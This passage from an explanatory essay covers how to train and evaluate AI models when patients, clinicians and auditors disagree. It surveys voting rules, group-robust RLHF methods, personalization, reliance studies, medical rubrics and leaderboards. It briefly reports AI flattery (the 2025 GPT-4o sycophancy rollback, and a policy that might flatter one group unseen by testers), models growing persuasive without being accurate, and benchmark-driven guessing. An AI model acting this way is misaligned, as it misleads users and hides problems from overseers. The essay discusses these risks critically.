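Requiring every group to approve a reply protects each group fully, but none of the four replies has every group's approval. The hospital could have the chatbot decline to answer and refer the patient to a pharmacist, but that may be a bad choice for someone who feels dizzy at night when every pharmacy is closed.

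Three rules with quite different justifications select D, which nobody would approve. The rules' agreement doesn't make D acceptable, because none of them uses the overseers' thresholds.

The rule may matter less when overseers are alike. Freedman had juries of 30 simulated people vote on responses to three moral questions under four voting rules. The rules agreed on the winner in 7 of 9 cases when all the jurors represented the same century, but in only 1 of 3 when the jurors came from three different centuries. The test is small and its jurors were simulated, but the result is consistent with the hospital example, where the groups differ sharply.

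### Adding a better reply

Suppose someone at the hospital writes a fifth reply, E. It briefly explains why the drug causes dizziness, names the step of the certified protocol that covers this case, and gives the chatbot's tested error rate when following that step. E benefits patients by 0.7 and clinicians and auditors by 0.65 each.

| Rule | Picks from A–D | Result for E |
|---|---|---|
| Most sign-offs | A | 100% sign off |
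| Highest average benefit | B | 0.6725 |
| Auditor veto, then highest average | C | Auditors accept E, and its average is higher than C's |
| Maximin | D | Lowest benefit is 0.65 |
| Weighted product | D | 0.67 |
| Maximal lottery | D | Beats A with 55%, B with 65%, C with 80% and D with 100% |
| Every group's sign-off | None | All three groups sign off |

Every rule in the table now picks E, and a pooled reward would too, since E has a Borda score of 75%. The rules had disagreed partly because the hospital had too few replies to choose from. D offers a little of each kind of evidence, while E connects them, so clinicians can see from the error rate how well the protocol works and patients can see from the explanation why it applies to them.

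To look for replies like E, a developer can use the reasons that overseers gave for rejecting the others. Freedman likewise recommends giving a jury a wide range of responses, so that it has a meaningful choice. A developer can also train a model to predict what people will agree on. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) collected ratings of how much participants agreed with candidate consensus statements. The researchers turned these into 10,434 comparisons and trained a reward model to predict which of two statements a person would prefer.

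Some voting rules would still not choose E because it is nobody's first choice. Freedman's main rule is instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly removes the response with the fewest first choices. Its advantage is that near-copies of a response can't change the result. In the hospital example, it would remove D and E first, then C. The auditors' votes would then move to B, and B would beat A by 55% to 45%.

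In other cases, there may be no reply that every group would approve. Comparing averages can also rule out mixtures of known replies. If every group received at least 0.6, the average across groups would also be at least 0.6. The highest such average among the first four replies is 0.545, so no mixture of them could have given every group an expected score of 0.6.

This calculation can't cover replies that nobody has written, but some demands conflict however a reply is worded. One group might approve only if the chatbot keeps urging a reluctant patient to see a doctor, and another only if it drops the subject. Demands can also exceed the space available, as when three groups each want 40% of a short reply for their preferred evidence, which adds up to 120%. The hospital then has to decide whose demands it won't fully meet, so the choice of rule matters again.

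### Training for the worst-off group

A developer can't choose by hand among replies to every possible question, so it has to build the rule into training. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, do this for the maximin rule. They look for the policy π that achieves the highest value of

min over groups g of E[r_g(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r_g is the reward model for group g and the last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

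The developer doesn't need to know the groups in advance but has to decide how many to look for. The method assigns each person to whichever reward model best explains their choices, refits each model to the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps. It then trains the policy in rounds, each time finding the group with the lowest average reward and updating the policy to raise that group's reward.

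Chakraborty and colleagues first showed what happens without such a rule by fitting a single reward model to simulated users from two groups with different tastes. The model predicted 70.4% of the second group's choices when the groups were equally large, but only 42.0%, worse than chance, when the first group was ten times larger.

They then trained a language model with 7 billion parameters and used GPT-4 to compare its answers with the starting model's. In one pair of groups, the MaxMin model won 57.5% of comparisons by the first group's standards and 60.0% by the second's. A model trained on a pooled reward, with users split 10 to 1 between the groups, won 55.1% and 45.1%. But the MaxMin runs appear to have used an even split, so a fairer comparison is pooled training on an even split, which won 56.0% and 52.0%. The test used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points could be due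 to chance.

Before applying maximin to fitted rewards, the developer also has to put the groups' scores on a common scale. Comparisons don't fix the level of a group's scores, so the patients' scores could all be 5 points too high, and patients might then never count as the worst-off group.

Another difficulty is that the group that most needs protection may have provided the least data. The error in a group's reward model is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons the group provides, so a model fitted to a group with 1% of the data has about ten times the error of one fitted to all of it. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) reports a small-scale test in which the minority fared about as well as the majority under MaxMin-RLHF only once it supplied about 20% of the data.

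Their remedy resembles the personal weights described earlier, except that each group, not each person, has its own weights on a few shared traits. They tested it on film reviews and math problems with small models and simulated groups:

| Task | Minority's share of data | Minority's score with MaxMin-RLHF | Minority's score with shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 |
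| Film reviews | 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 |
| Math problems | 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| Math problems | 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| Math problems | 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Training on the groups' true rewards gave the minority 0.808 for film reviews and 0.415 for math, so both methods fell well short. Sharing helped most when the minority had little data, and on the math problems it made results slightly worse once the minority supplied 15% or more. For the hospital's auditors, this suggests borrowing data from other groups at first, then checking whether a separate model does better as more of the auditors' judgments come in.

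*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea without a reward model. It adapts DPO to minimize the average penalty of whichever group has the highest average. After each comparison, the method increases the weight of the chooser's group, by more if the policy predicted the choice badly. The next update favors groups with high accumulated penalties. On opinion data from different parts of the world, this improved results for the worst-performing groups. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the objective may be "overly conservative" and reduce average performance, and they also explore a compromise between the worst case and the average.

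A group can have a high penalty even if training hasn't neglected it. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that the method limits the largest penalty, not how far each group is from its own best result. Suppose patients choose almost at random, so no model can reduce their penalty below 0.69, the level for a coin toss. The auditors' penalty is 0.60 but could be 0.20. The method concentrates on the patients' penalty, which it can't reduce, and does little to reduce the auditors' penalty.

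### Training on head-to-head votes

Nash learning from human feedback is the training version of the maximal lottery. It starts from the margin between two replies:

M(y, z) = P(y ≻ z) − P(z ≻ y)

D wins 55% of the vote against A, so its margin over A is 0.55 − 0.45, or 0.10. The method uses a game in which one policy picks y and a rival picks z. The goal is to find the policy with the best average margin against its toughest rival, while keeping both policies close to the starting model.

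Sometimes no reply beats all the others. Suppose three equal groups rank three replies from best to worst. The first group ranks them X, Y, Z, the second Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. Two-thirds of people then prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X. Without a limit on drifting, the method gives each reply a third of the time, because any policy that favored one reply would lose to some other policy. A user who asks the same question twice may therefore get different replies.

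Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning has the lowest worst-case distortion that any method can guarantee from one comparison per person. If people's choices are fairly reliable (η = 10) and there is enough data, it delivers at least a fifth of the best achievable average benefit. This holds for any starting model, any selection of reply pairs for people to compare, and any limit on how far training may move the model. Near-copies of replies also harm Nash learning less than they harm a pooled reward. In the earlier examples, X lost its lead when the developer added a copy of another reply, but X still beat every other reply head to head, so the maximal lottery would still select it.

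The guarantee still allows large losses. In the example of the rare warning, every reply wins exactly half of its comparisons, so all policies tie and Nash learning does not favor the warning. The guarantee also covers only the average over the whole population, so a policy can meet it while serving one group badly.

### Setting a floor for each group

A developer can maximize average benefit while protecting particular groups. Brodkey and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Latham and Moharrami that maximizes a population's benefit, with a penalty for drifting, subject to a minimum benefit for each protected group. This kind of constrained optimization can work by giving a group extra weight in the reward while its benefit is below the minimum and reducing that weight once its benefit is above it.

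In the hospital example, suppose every group must receive at least a certain average benefit, and the chatbot may mix A, B, C and D:

| Floor for every group | Best policy | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Always B | 0.545 |
| 0.4 | B half the time, D half the time | 0.5225 |
| 0.5 | Always D | 0.5 |
| Above 0.5 | None | None |

A low floor gives the same result as maximizing the average, and the highest achievable floor gives the same result as maximin. The hospital can therefore see how much the average falls with each increase in protection. Raising the floor from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers the average by only 0.0225.

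A floor on the average doesn't protect each patient, however. When the chatbot mixes B and D equally, the patients' average is 0.4, but half of them get a reply worth 0.3. This may be tolerable for the style of an explanation, but for dangerous doses the hospital needs a limit on every reply, because a safe answer to one patient can't make up for a dangerous answer to another.

### Rewarding agreement between opposed groups

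Another approach rewards replies that people approve of even though they usually disagree. Its best-known use is Community Notes, the system on X in which users write notes that add context to posts and other users rate whether those notes are helpful. Meta has adopted the approach for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula at its core:

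predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i_u is how generously user u rates, and f_u · f_n measures how well the user's viewpoint matches the note's. The note's helpfulness score is i_n. A note can score well only if its ratings are higher than this match in viewpoints would explain.

Suppose 90 raters have viewpoint +1, 10 have viewpoint −1, and the formula's first two terms are zero. All 90 like the first note, and none of the other 10 do. The formula fits this with i_n = 0.5 and f_n = 0.5, which predicts a rating of 1 from the 90 and 0 from the 10. A second note is liked by 80% of each side, so its i_n is 0.8 and its f_n is 0. The first note is more popular overall, 90% to 80%, but the second has the higher helpfulness score.

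*Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that the algorithm learns users' viewpoints and the notes' cross-group appeal together from the votes alone, so nobody has to say which side they are on. This is useful where asking people about their politics would be intrusive, but the algorithm can find only divisions that show up in the votes. If the hospital's auditors rated few replies, their disagreement with everyone else might barely affect the estimated viewpoints.

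Li and colleagues propose using the helpfulness score to train language models that write notes. A reward model would predict how different types of users would rate a note, and the system would estimate the note's score from those predictions. Training would then teach the language model to write notes with higher estimated scores. People would still rate the finished notes and decide which ones to publish.

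They also warn that a model trained only on this score could start writing in a bland, inoffensive style, and suggest also rewarding new approaches. A more serious risk is that notes become persuasive without being accurate. People on opposite sides can share a mistake, and a model could learn which mistakes they share. For the hospital, approval across groups would be good evidence that a reply is acceptable, but doctors should still check the dose.

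In the hospital example, A, B and C each have approval from only one group, and D has none. A rule that required approval from opposed groups would reject all four and accept E. Such a rule is therefore most useful for choosing among many candidates, when it is acceptable to show nothing if none qualifies.

### Different replies for different groups

So far every user has received a reply from the same policy. A group-conditioned policy can answer users from different groups differently. If each group in the hospital example asked the question for itself, the chatbot could give patients A, clinicians B and auditors C. Every group would then get a benefit of 1 and sign off, while the best single reply, E, gives an average benefit of 0.6725.

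Brodkey and colleagues developed a method for this called groupwise learning from human feedback. It handles overlapping groups, such as older people and clinicians. Training a separate policy for every combination of groups would quickly become impractical, because ten groups can have up to 1,024 combinations.

Their method instead keeps one set of reply probabilities per group. When a user arrives, it takes a weighted average of the probabilities for all of that user's groups. The user compares two replies, and the method updates the probabilities and weights for each of those groups. The final policy averages the policies from every round of training. Each user needs to make only one comparison.

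Given enough data, every group gets the same worst-case guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. Each group's result is compared with that of the best single policy for the group. If a group's members share a favorite reply and the limit on drifting allows it, the group's distortion approaches 1, which means the group loses almost nothing. Small groups need more time because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of users from the group.

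The researchers tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They simulated one comparison per person and measured how well each policy served six overlapping groups, including everyone and groups defined by age, gender and coffee expertise. They repeated the test on ratings from a language model that played 16 personas and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?"

| Method | Worst-group distortion, coffee | Worst-group distortion, sky answers |
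|---|---|---|
| Groupwise learning | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same method with one group for everyone | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Choosing at random, with no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

A distortion of 1.08 means the worst-served group got about 93% of the benefit of its own best single policy. At 1.28, it got about 78%. For coffee, both methods that gave everyone the same policy served the worst-off group less well than choosing at random. They raised the population's average benefit but lowered it for several groups.

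These results support tailoring replies to groups, but the test was far simpler than training a chatbot. The methods chose among four or six fixed options, and the researchers used their judgment to select the coffee groups after some exposure to the data. In the main test, people always chose the coffee they had rated higher, a case the theory's guarantees don't cover. The advantage over Nash learning remained when choices were less consistent (1.09 against 1.27), but at the highest noise levels one version of groupwise learning did slightly worse on coffee than choosing at random.

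### When the chatbot doesn't know the group

Groupwise learning requires knowing people's groups both during training and afterward. Brodkey and colleagues note that chatbots with user accounts can use custom instructions, settings and memory to identify a user's group. But this information may be wrong or out of date, and a clinician may be using the chatbot as a patient.

Mistakes can cancel the benefit. Suppose the chatbot guesses each person's group and, when it is wrong, picks one of the other two at random. A patient gets 1 from a correct guess and an average of 0.15 from a wrong one. The chatbot has to be right at least 65% of the time for patients to do better than with E, which requires no guess.

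Inferring what a group wants is also difficult. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) steers models with a profile of a person's or group's values. For groups defined by religion, this raised one model's accuracy in predicting answers to opinion questions from 44.5% to 57.4%, but the model was still wrong more than 40% of the time. The hospital could avoid much of the guessing by asking users whether they want a short explanation, the test results or the protocol.

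Knowing the user's group still wouldn't resolve every conflict. A hospital chatbot mostly serves patients, while clinicians and auditors judge the replies those patients receive. Giving every patient reply A would please patients but wouldn't address the clinicians' and auditors' objections. Personalization resolves a disagreement only when people care just about the replies they receive themselves, and many overseers are responsible for the replies other people receive.

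### What every group should share

The hospital's safety limits should therefore apply to every user, whatever their group, and training should personalize only among replies that meet those limits. Groupwise learning keeps every group's policy within the same distance of the starting model, but this doesn't ensure safety, because a starting model can itself give dangerous advice.

Facts should stay the same too. The chatbot can describe a drug's risks in plain words to a patient and in technical terms to a clinician, but it should report the same risks and error rate to both. Its advice should still depend on the patient's medical circumstances, because those change the facts. If pregnancy changes which drug is safe, for example, the chatbot should change its advice, whatever the patient prefers to hear.

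Duties to third parties also limit personalization. If the dizzy patient asks whether they can drive, other people on the road share the risk. A group of users who dislike warnings shouldn't be able to train the chatbot to leave out a warning about driving, because the others at risk have no say in the group's preferences.

Even within these limits, personalization could raise every group's approval by giving each group the kind of evidence it already trusts, whether or not that trust is warranted. Suppose the chatbot's error rate rises from 5% to 20%. Clinicians who receive B would see the change. Patients who receive A would see an explanation as fluent as before, and their trust might not fall. If everyone received the error rate, a patient could notice the problem or ask a doctor about it.

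The flattery in the 2025 GPT-4o update shows this risk is real. A group-conditioned policy could make such a problem harder to find. If the policy flattered only one group, its average scores might look normal, and testers from other groups would never see the flattering replies.

Refusing to personalize also has drawbacks. A patient who can't understand a protocol gains little from receiving it, and good doctors adapt their explanations to each patient. It is better to personalize how the chatbot presents evidence while keeping the essential evidence in every version. The hospital could use E's content for everyone, show patients the explanation first and clinicians the error rate first, and let anyone open the full version.

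The hospital could test this by posing as a member of each group, asking the same question each time, and listing the factual claims in the replies. Differences in order and vocabulary would be fine. If only the auditors' reply included the error rate, or only the clinicians' reply included advice against driving, the hospital should correct the policy before release.

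## Evaluating a model for overseers who disagree

Reporting one average in the final test can hide overseers' disagreement, even if the developer preserved it through every stage of training. Suppose the hospital has two versions of its chatbot and collects 1,000 sign-off decisions on each, from different people.

| Group | Decisions per version | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change in points | Standard error |
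|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 450 | 92% | 98% | +6 | 1.4 |
| Clinicians | 350 | 70% | 72% | +2 | 3.4 |
| Auditors | 200 | 40% | 30% | −10 | 4.7 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 73.9% | 75.3% | +1.4 | 1.9 |

A developer who saw only the last row would probably release version 2. The standard error shows how much a change would typically vary by chance if the hospital repeated the test with new people. For approval rates p₁ and p₂ from n₁ and n₂ decisions, it is

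√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

For auditors, the standard error of the change is √(0.4 × 0.6/200 + 0.3 × 0.7/200), or 0.047. Their approval fell by 2.1 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a change that large only about 3.5% of the time. The pooled gain is only 0.7 standard errors, which is well within noise, and it hides a drop in auditors' approval that is probably real.

The average also depends on how many people of each kind the hospital asked. If the three groups counted equally, version 1 would lead by 67.3% to 66.7%. Reporting each group's results separately, called disaggregated evaluation, avoids both problems, but it makes the smallest group's sample size much more important.

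### How many auditors are enough

With 200 decisions per version, the hospital has only a 56% chance of detecting a true fall from 40% to 30%, if it counts a change as real when chance would produce it less than 5% of the time. To raise that to the conventional 80%, each version needs about

7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

decisions, which comes to 353. (The 7.84 follows from the 5% and the 80%.) Detecting a fall of 5 points would take about 1,470. If auditors stayed at 20% of the sample, the hospital would need 1,765 decisions in total to get 353 from them, so it's cheaper to ask auditors more often and correct for this when calculating the average.

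These formulas assume that every decision is independent. If ten auditors made 20 decisions each, a single strict auditor could account for much of the result. With even a correlation of 0.1 among each auditor's decisions, the 200 decisions contain about as much information as 69 independent ones.

The hospital can recover some precision by showing the same auditors both versions' replies to the same questions, in random order. Suppose 30 of their approvals turn into refusals and 10 refusals turn into approvals. Approval still falls from 80 to 60, but the fall is now about 3.2 standard errors, because differences in strictness between auditors cancel out.

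### Relying on right and wrong replies

Patients' approval rose by 6 points, more than four standard errors, but the replies may not have become more accurate. Suppose doctors check the replies that patients judged and find that 405 were right and 45 were wrong under each version.

| | Right replies: version 1 → version 2 | Wrong replies: version 1 → version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient relied on the reply | 387 → 399 | 27 → 42 |
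| Patient did not | 18 → 6 | 18 → 3 |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Version 2 of the chatbot reduces under-reliance from 18 cases to 6 but increases over-reliance from 27 to 42. Of the 27 extra sign-offs, 15 went to wrong replies. The chatbot has become more persuasive but not more accurate, and whether patients are better off depends on how much harm the wrong replies do.

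The table can't show whether a patient who rejected a wrong reply had spotted the error or was just suspicious of everything. In many experiments, people therefore decide first, then see the AI's advice and can change their minds. Researchers then calculate how often people who started out wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who started out right resisted incorrect advice. If clinicians switched to correct advice in 30 of 40 cases (75%) but resisted incorrect advice in only 8 of 20 (40%), that would suggest they defer to the chatbot more than they evaluate it.

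This method could make the hospital's chatbot look safer than it will be. It requires people to give their own answer before they see advice, which is itself a way to reduce over-reliance, and most patients ask a chatbot because they have no answer of their own. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and 7 used simulated AI systems, so the results may not carry over to clinicians or auditors either.

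### Stated trust and actual reliance

Measuring how much people say they trust the chatbot is easier than watching what they do, but it is a poor substitute. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, people who reported more trust followed the AI's recommendations more often, but trust explained only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed them. People with less trust relied more on the underlying evidence. A fall in trust might therefore mean that people have started checking the evidence, which the hospital should welcome.

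The gap between ratings and reliance can be much larger. Participants in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) rated one unhelpful assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet they followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. When participants got no feedback on their answers, how much they relied on an assistant was unrelated to its quality, but their ratings still reflected its quality somewhat. Behavior therefore isn't always the better measure, because ratings may reflect problems that people have noticed but not acted on.

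People sometimes rely on what they don't trust because it is convenient. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but used AI more, partly because they could ask it questions in private without being judged. A patient with an embarrassing symptom may turn to AI for the same reason. The gap between trust and reliance also predates chatbots. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi et al., 2023) describes a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system made users' confidence in its reliability more accurate but hardly changed their willingness to take its advice.

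The hospital should therefore record both how reliable patients think the chatbot is and whether they follow its advice. If patients rate the chatbot as unreliable and follow it anyway, more warnings probably won't help, and the hospital will have to fix the replies or stop the chatbot from answering those questions.

### Rubrics written by experts

Someone has to judge which replies are right before the table of right and wrong replies can be filled in. For open-ended medical answers, the best-known approach is OpenAI's HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares its design with HealthBench's, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for these conversations. A criterion might be that the reply tells the patient to call an ambulance. An AI grader decides whether a reply meets each criterion.

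Physicians often disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians and found that they split on 22.5% of cases. Much of their agreement on the rest could be due to chance, because physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, and two people answering at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time.

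Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in judgments, so a few strict physicians aren't the main source of disagreement. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and the other 81.8% was specific to the case. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases with missing context or ambiguous phrasing, against 13.2% of cases without any uncertainty. They split on 13.4% of cases where the uncertainty was medical and no further information could remove it. A hospital that writes its own test cases should therefore include the patient's age, medication and history, although missing context and ambiguous phrasing explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

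Nobody knows how much of the rest is real conflict. About 94% of the cases had only two graders, and no physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't separate firm differences of opinion from wavering. Even a better automated grader couldn't agree with all the physicians, because they don't agree among themselves. On a measure that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, GPT-4.1, the automated grader, scored 0.709 against physicians' judgments, and physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the theme.

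Newer benchmarks use different cases and scoring. HealthBench Professional selects 525 difficult cases from 15,079 conversations by clinicians. *MDIA* (2026) lists scores of 0.437 for physicians' written answers and 0.590 for ChatGPT for Clinicians, the best published result at the time. The score is the points a reply earns, minus penalties, divided by the points available, so strengths can offset dangerous mistakes. A reply that earns 16 of 20 points and loses 5 for a dangerous dose still gets 55%.

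*ClinConsensus*, which covers 2,500 Chinese clinical cases with 30 criteria each, gives no credit to a reply that meets too few of them. This is closer to a sign-off threshold than an average is. But a reply can meet enough criteria and miss the most important one, so the hospital should still treat a dangerous dose as an automatic failure.

Developers can also apply rubrics to products already in use. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) graded 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers in its search results, against 41,180 physician-written criteria. This rubric, too, represents what physicians want. Patients may need a way to challenge advice, and auditors may need an error rate, but a model can score well without providing either. Each group with standing should write criteria for its own questions, and the hospital should report each group's scores separately.

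### Whether the model represents a range of views

On some questions, a good response should describe several positions. Overton pluralism, named after the "Overton window" of publicly acceptable opinions, is the goal of covering the whole range of reasonable views in one response. A simple measure is the share of those views that the response represents. If patients hold three reasonable views about whether to continue a burdensome treatment and the chatbot presents two, its response covers 67% of the views. If 10% of patients hold the missing view, the response represents the views of 90% of patients. This second figure can be high even if every response leaves out the same minority.

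The benchmarks differ mainly in how they determine which views count. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that OvertonBench uses people's judgments of which perspectives are acceptable, while WildSCOPE and PluralEval use claims extracted from online discussions and VITAL focuses on health care. All of them can measure coverage only of the views their data collection captured. A benchmark built from one country's social media may be a fair test for that country, but it should specify the population. Measuring variety in wording would not be enough, since ten differently phrased replies can all express the same view.

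The scores also depend on which model does the judging. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) tested several ways to produce pluralistic responses, using a language model to judge whether a response supports a given view. Changing the judging model raised an existing method's score on one measure from 31.4 to 60.3, though the paper's own method still scored higher each time. The hospital could use such scores to compare versions under the same judge, but a target such as "60% coverage" would mean little unless people checked the judge's work.

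High coverage isn't always desirable. If someone asks for the maximum dose of a drug, the chatbot shouldn't give a popular mistake as much space as the correct answer. Coverage also doesn't imply sign-off, because a reply can mention everyone's view and still recommend something that half of them reject.

### Leaderboards that pool votes

The most visible chatbot evaluations have the same weakness as pooled rewards. Arena, formerly LMArena, fits Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes between two models' responses, so its ranking tends to favor compromises in the way Halpern and colleagues describe for reward models.

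*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows how a leaderboard based on pairwise comparisons can hide disagreement among users. Suppose 60% of users rank six models a, b, c, d, e, f and the other 40% rank them in reverse. The leaderboard lists them from a to f, so its top three are the models the 40% like least. The paper then constructs a second population with exactly the same pairwise results, but in which everyone's favorite is a, b or c. Both populations produce the same leaderboard, so users can't tell from it whether the top three include everyone's favorite or are the worst models for 40% of users.

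A top-k list passes a proposed test called local stability if, for each model outside the list, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to every model on the list. In the first population, 40% prefer f to all of the top three, which exceeds one-third, so the list fails. The proposed method for building better lists needs several comparisons from each user. Its proven guarantee allows roughly 16/k instead of 1/k, which is over 100% of users for a top-ten list and so rules out nothing. On data from Arena, the method did much better than its guarantee, while the standard ranking could violate stability.

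Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, looked for such divisions in 89,193 decisive Arena votes on 52 models. The overall ranking gave the winner a high enough probability for 21% of votes, while at least one of a set of five rankings did so for over 96%. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because a vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings predicts it. Two opposite rankings could cover nearly every vote even if users voted at random.

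Their results by language are more informative. Votes on prompts in the same language agreed much more than votes overall. Some of this agreement could be overfitting, since the researchers tested each ranking on the votes used to fit it, and some groups had as few as 50 votes. But random groups of votes separated the models less clearly, so noise probably isn't the whole explanation. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) points out that Arena's voters are anonymous and that prompt language is the only available sign of which group they belong to. Researchers therefore can't use these votes to tell whether, for example, doctors and patients disagree.

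HUMAINE, a leaderboard from the research platform Prolific, records more about its voters. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK from 22 demographic groups. Each person chose a topic, talked with two of 28 models at once for at least three turns, and compared the models on five measures. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from the French company Mistral ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over.

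Participants declared a tie in 10% of comparisons when choosing an overall winner, but in 65% when comparing models on trust, ethics and safety. The more likely reason is that a short conversation about a topic of one's choice seldom reveals whether a model is reliable or treats groups equally, though the models may have been equally safe. Leaderboards like this can show which model people like, but they shouldn't replace tests of whether a model is trustworthy.

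### Credit for admitting uncertainty

Even a benchmark with undisputed answers can reward the wrong behavior. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that if a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a model can expect a higher score from guessing than from saying "I don't know", because any guess has some chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

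Suppose two models have the same knowledge. On 100 questions, the cautious one answers 70, gets 63 right and answers "I don't know" to the rest. The other gives the same 70 answers, guesses on the remaining 30 and gets 6 of those right. The guessing model has the higher accuracy, 69% to 63%, although it makes 31 errors and the cautious model makes 7.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model has a chance p of being right, answering is worth

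p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

on average, which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, each error costs 3 points. The cautious model then scores 63 − 21, or 42, and the guesser scores 69 − 93, or −24. They want existing benchmarks to adopt this scoring, since developers will keep optimizing for the main leaderboards if only a few specialized tests penalize guessing.

Overseers who disagree can also use the threshold to express how much risk they accept. A patient asking about a common cold might accept 0.75, while a clinician asking about a dose might want 0.99, where one error cancels out 99 right answers. The hospital can report the chatbot's score at each threshold instead of averaging the scores. It should also track how often the chatbot declines to answer, because "I don't know" scores 0 and so carries no penalty, even when a patient urgently needs help.

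### A release procedure

The hospital should write down its groups, thresholds and rule for releasing a version before it sees any results. Otherwise it could pick a group that improved and use that group's results to justify the release.

Overseers who refuse to sign off should give a reason, and the hospital should count reasons separately for patients, clinicians and auditors. If auditors cite a missing error rate in most of their new refusals, the developer knows what to fix. These counts can reveal a drop in one role's approval that the average hides, but they miss differences within a role, such as when the chatbot misunderstands only patients who speak a particular dialect.

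It also produces false alarms. Three roles and four reasons make 12 figures. If these were independent and nothing had changed, there would still be a 46% chance that at least one looked significant at the 5% level. Even if the hospital tested only the three role totals, a common correction would require a result that chance would produce less than 1.7% of the time. The auditors' fall doesn't qualify, because chance would produce one that large 3.5% of the time. The hospital should run a second test with new decisions before either announcing that version 2 is worse for auditors or dismissing the fall. The test would take a few days, while a real loss could last until the next version.

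Setting a floor for each group stops a large group's gains from offsetting a small group's losses. Suppose the hospital requires at least 35% of auditors' decisions to be sign-offs. Version 1's 40% seems to pass, but with 200 decisions its margin of error is about 7 points, so the true rate could be 33%. If the developer has to show that the rate is above the floor, it needs about 370 decisions. The developer could still meet the floor through persuasion, so the hospital also needs a limit on how often people rely on wrong replies. Version 2 would fail any sensible limit, since patients relied on 93% of its wrong replies.

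Even when the test questions are new, the evaluation needs overseers whose judgments weren't used in training, because the model may have learned the original overseers' particular tastes. If auditors whose judgments shaped the model approve 55% of its replies and new auditors approve 30%, the developer has trained the model to suit a few individuals. The new auditors may still share the old ones' blind spots if the hospital recruited both groups in the same way.

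Repeated use also makes a held-out panel less reliable. If the developer tries ten equally good versions on 200 auditor decisions each and keeps the one with the highest approval, its measured approval will be about 5 points too high. A final panel should judge only the version the hospital intends to release.

**Re-testing after deployment.** Real patients ask questions that no test included, and their trust changes with experience. For example, certificates lost most of their effect once people had used the AI. Hekler and Buettner report that the FDA's 2025 draft guidance puts more weight on monitoring devices after approval. They also list a widely deployed system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Among other problems, the system performed poorly outside the data used to develop it.

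Chat logs help, but as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes, they show what users say next, not what they privately believe or later do. A patient who types "thanks" may follow the advice, ignore it or call a doctor. Thumbs-up ratings have the same limitation, and relying on them can contribute to sycophancy, as the GPT-4o rollback showed. The hospital could call a random sample of consenting patients a week later and have doctors review the model's replies to them. A sample can still miss rare dangers, just as it can before release.

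**A record of overruled objections.** Some group will usually object to whatever the hospital releases. An entry might look like this:

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Objection | Auditors want every reply to list all the steps of the certified protocol |
| Decision | Overruled by the medical director; replies link to the steps instead |
| Reason | With the full list, fewer patients noticed the warning about driving |
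| Evidence that would reopen the case | Patients skip a required step more often than before |
| Review date | Three months after release |

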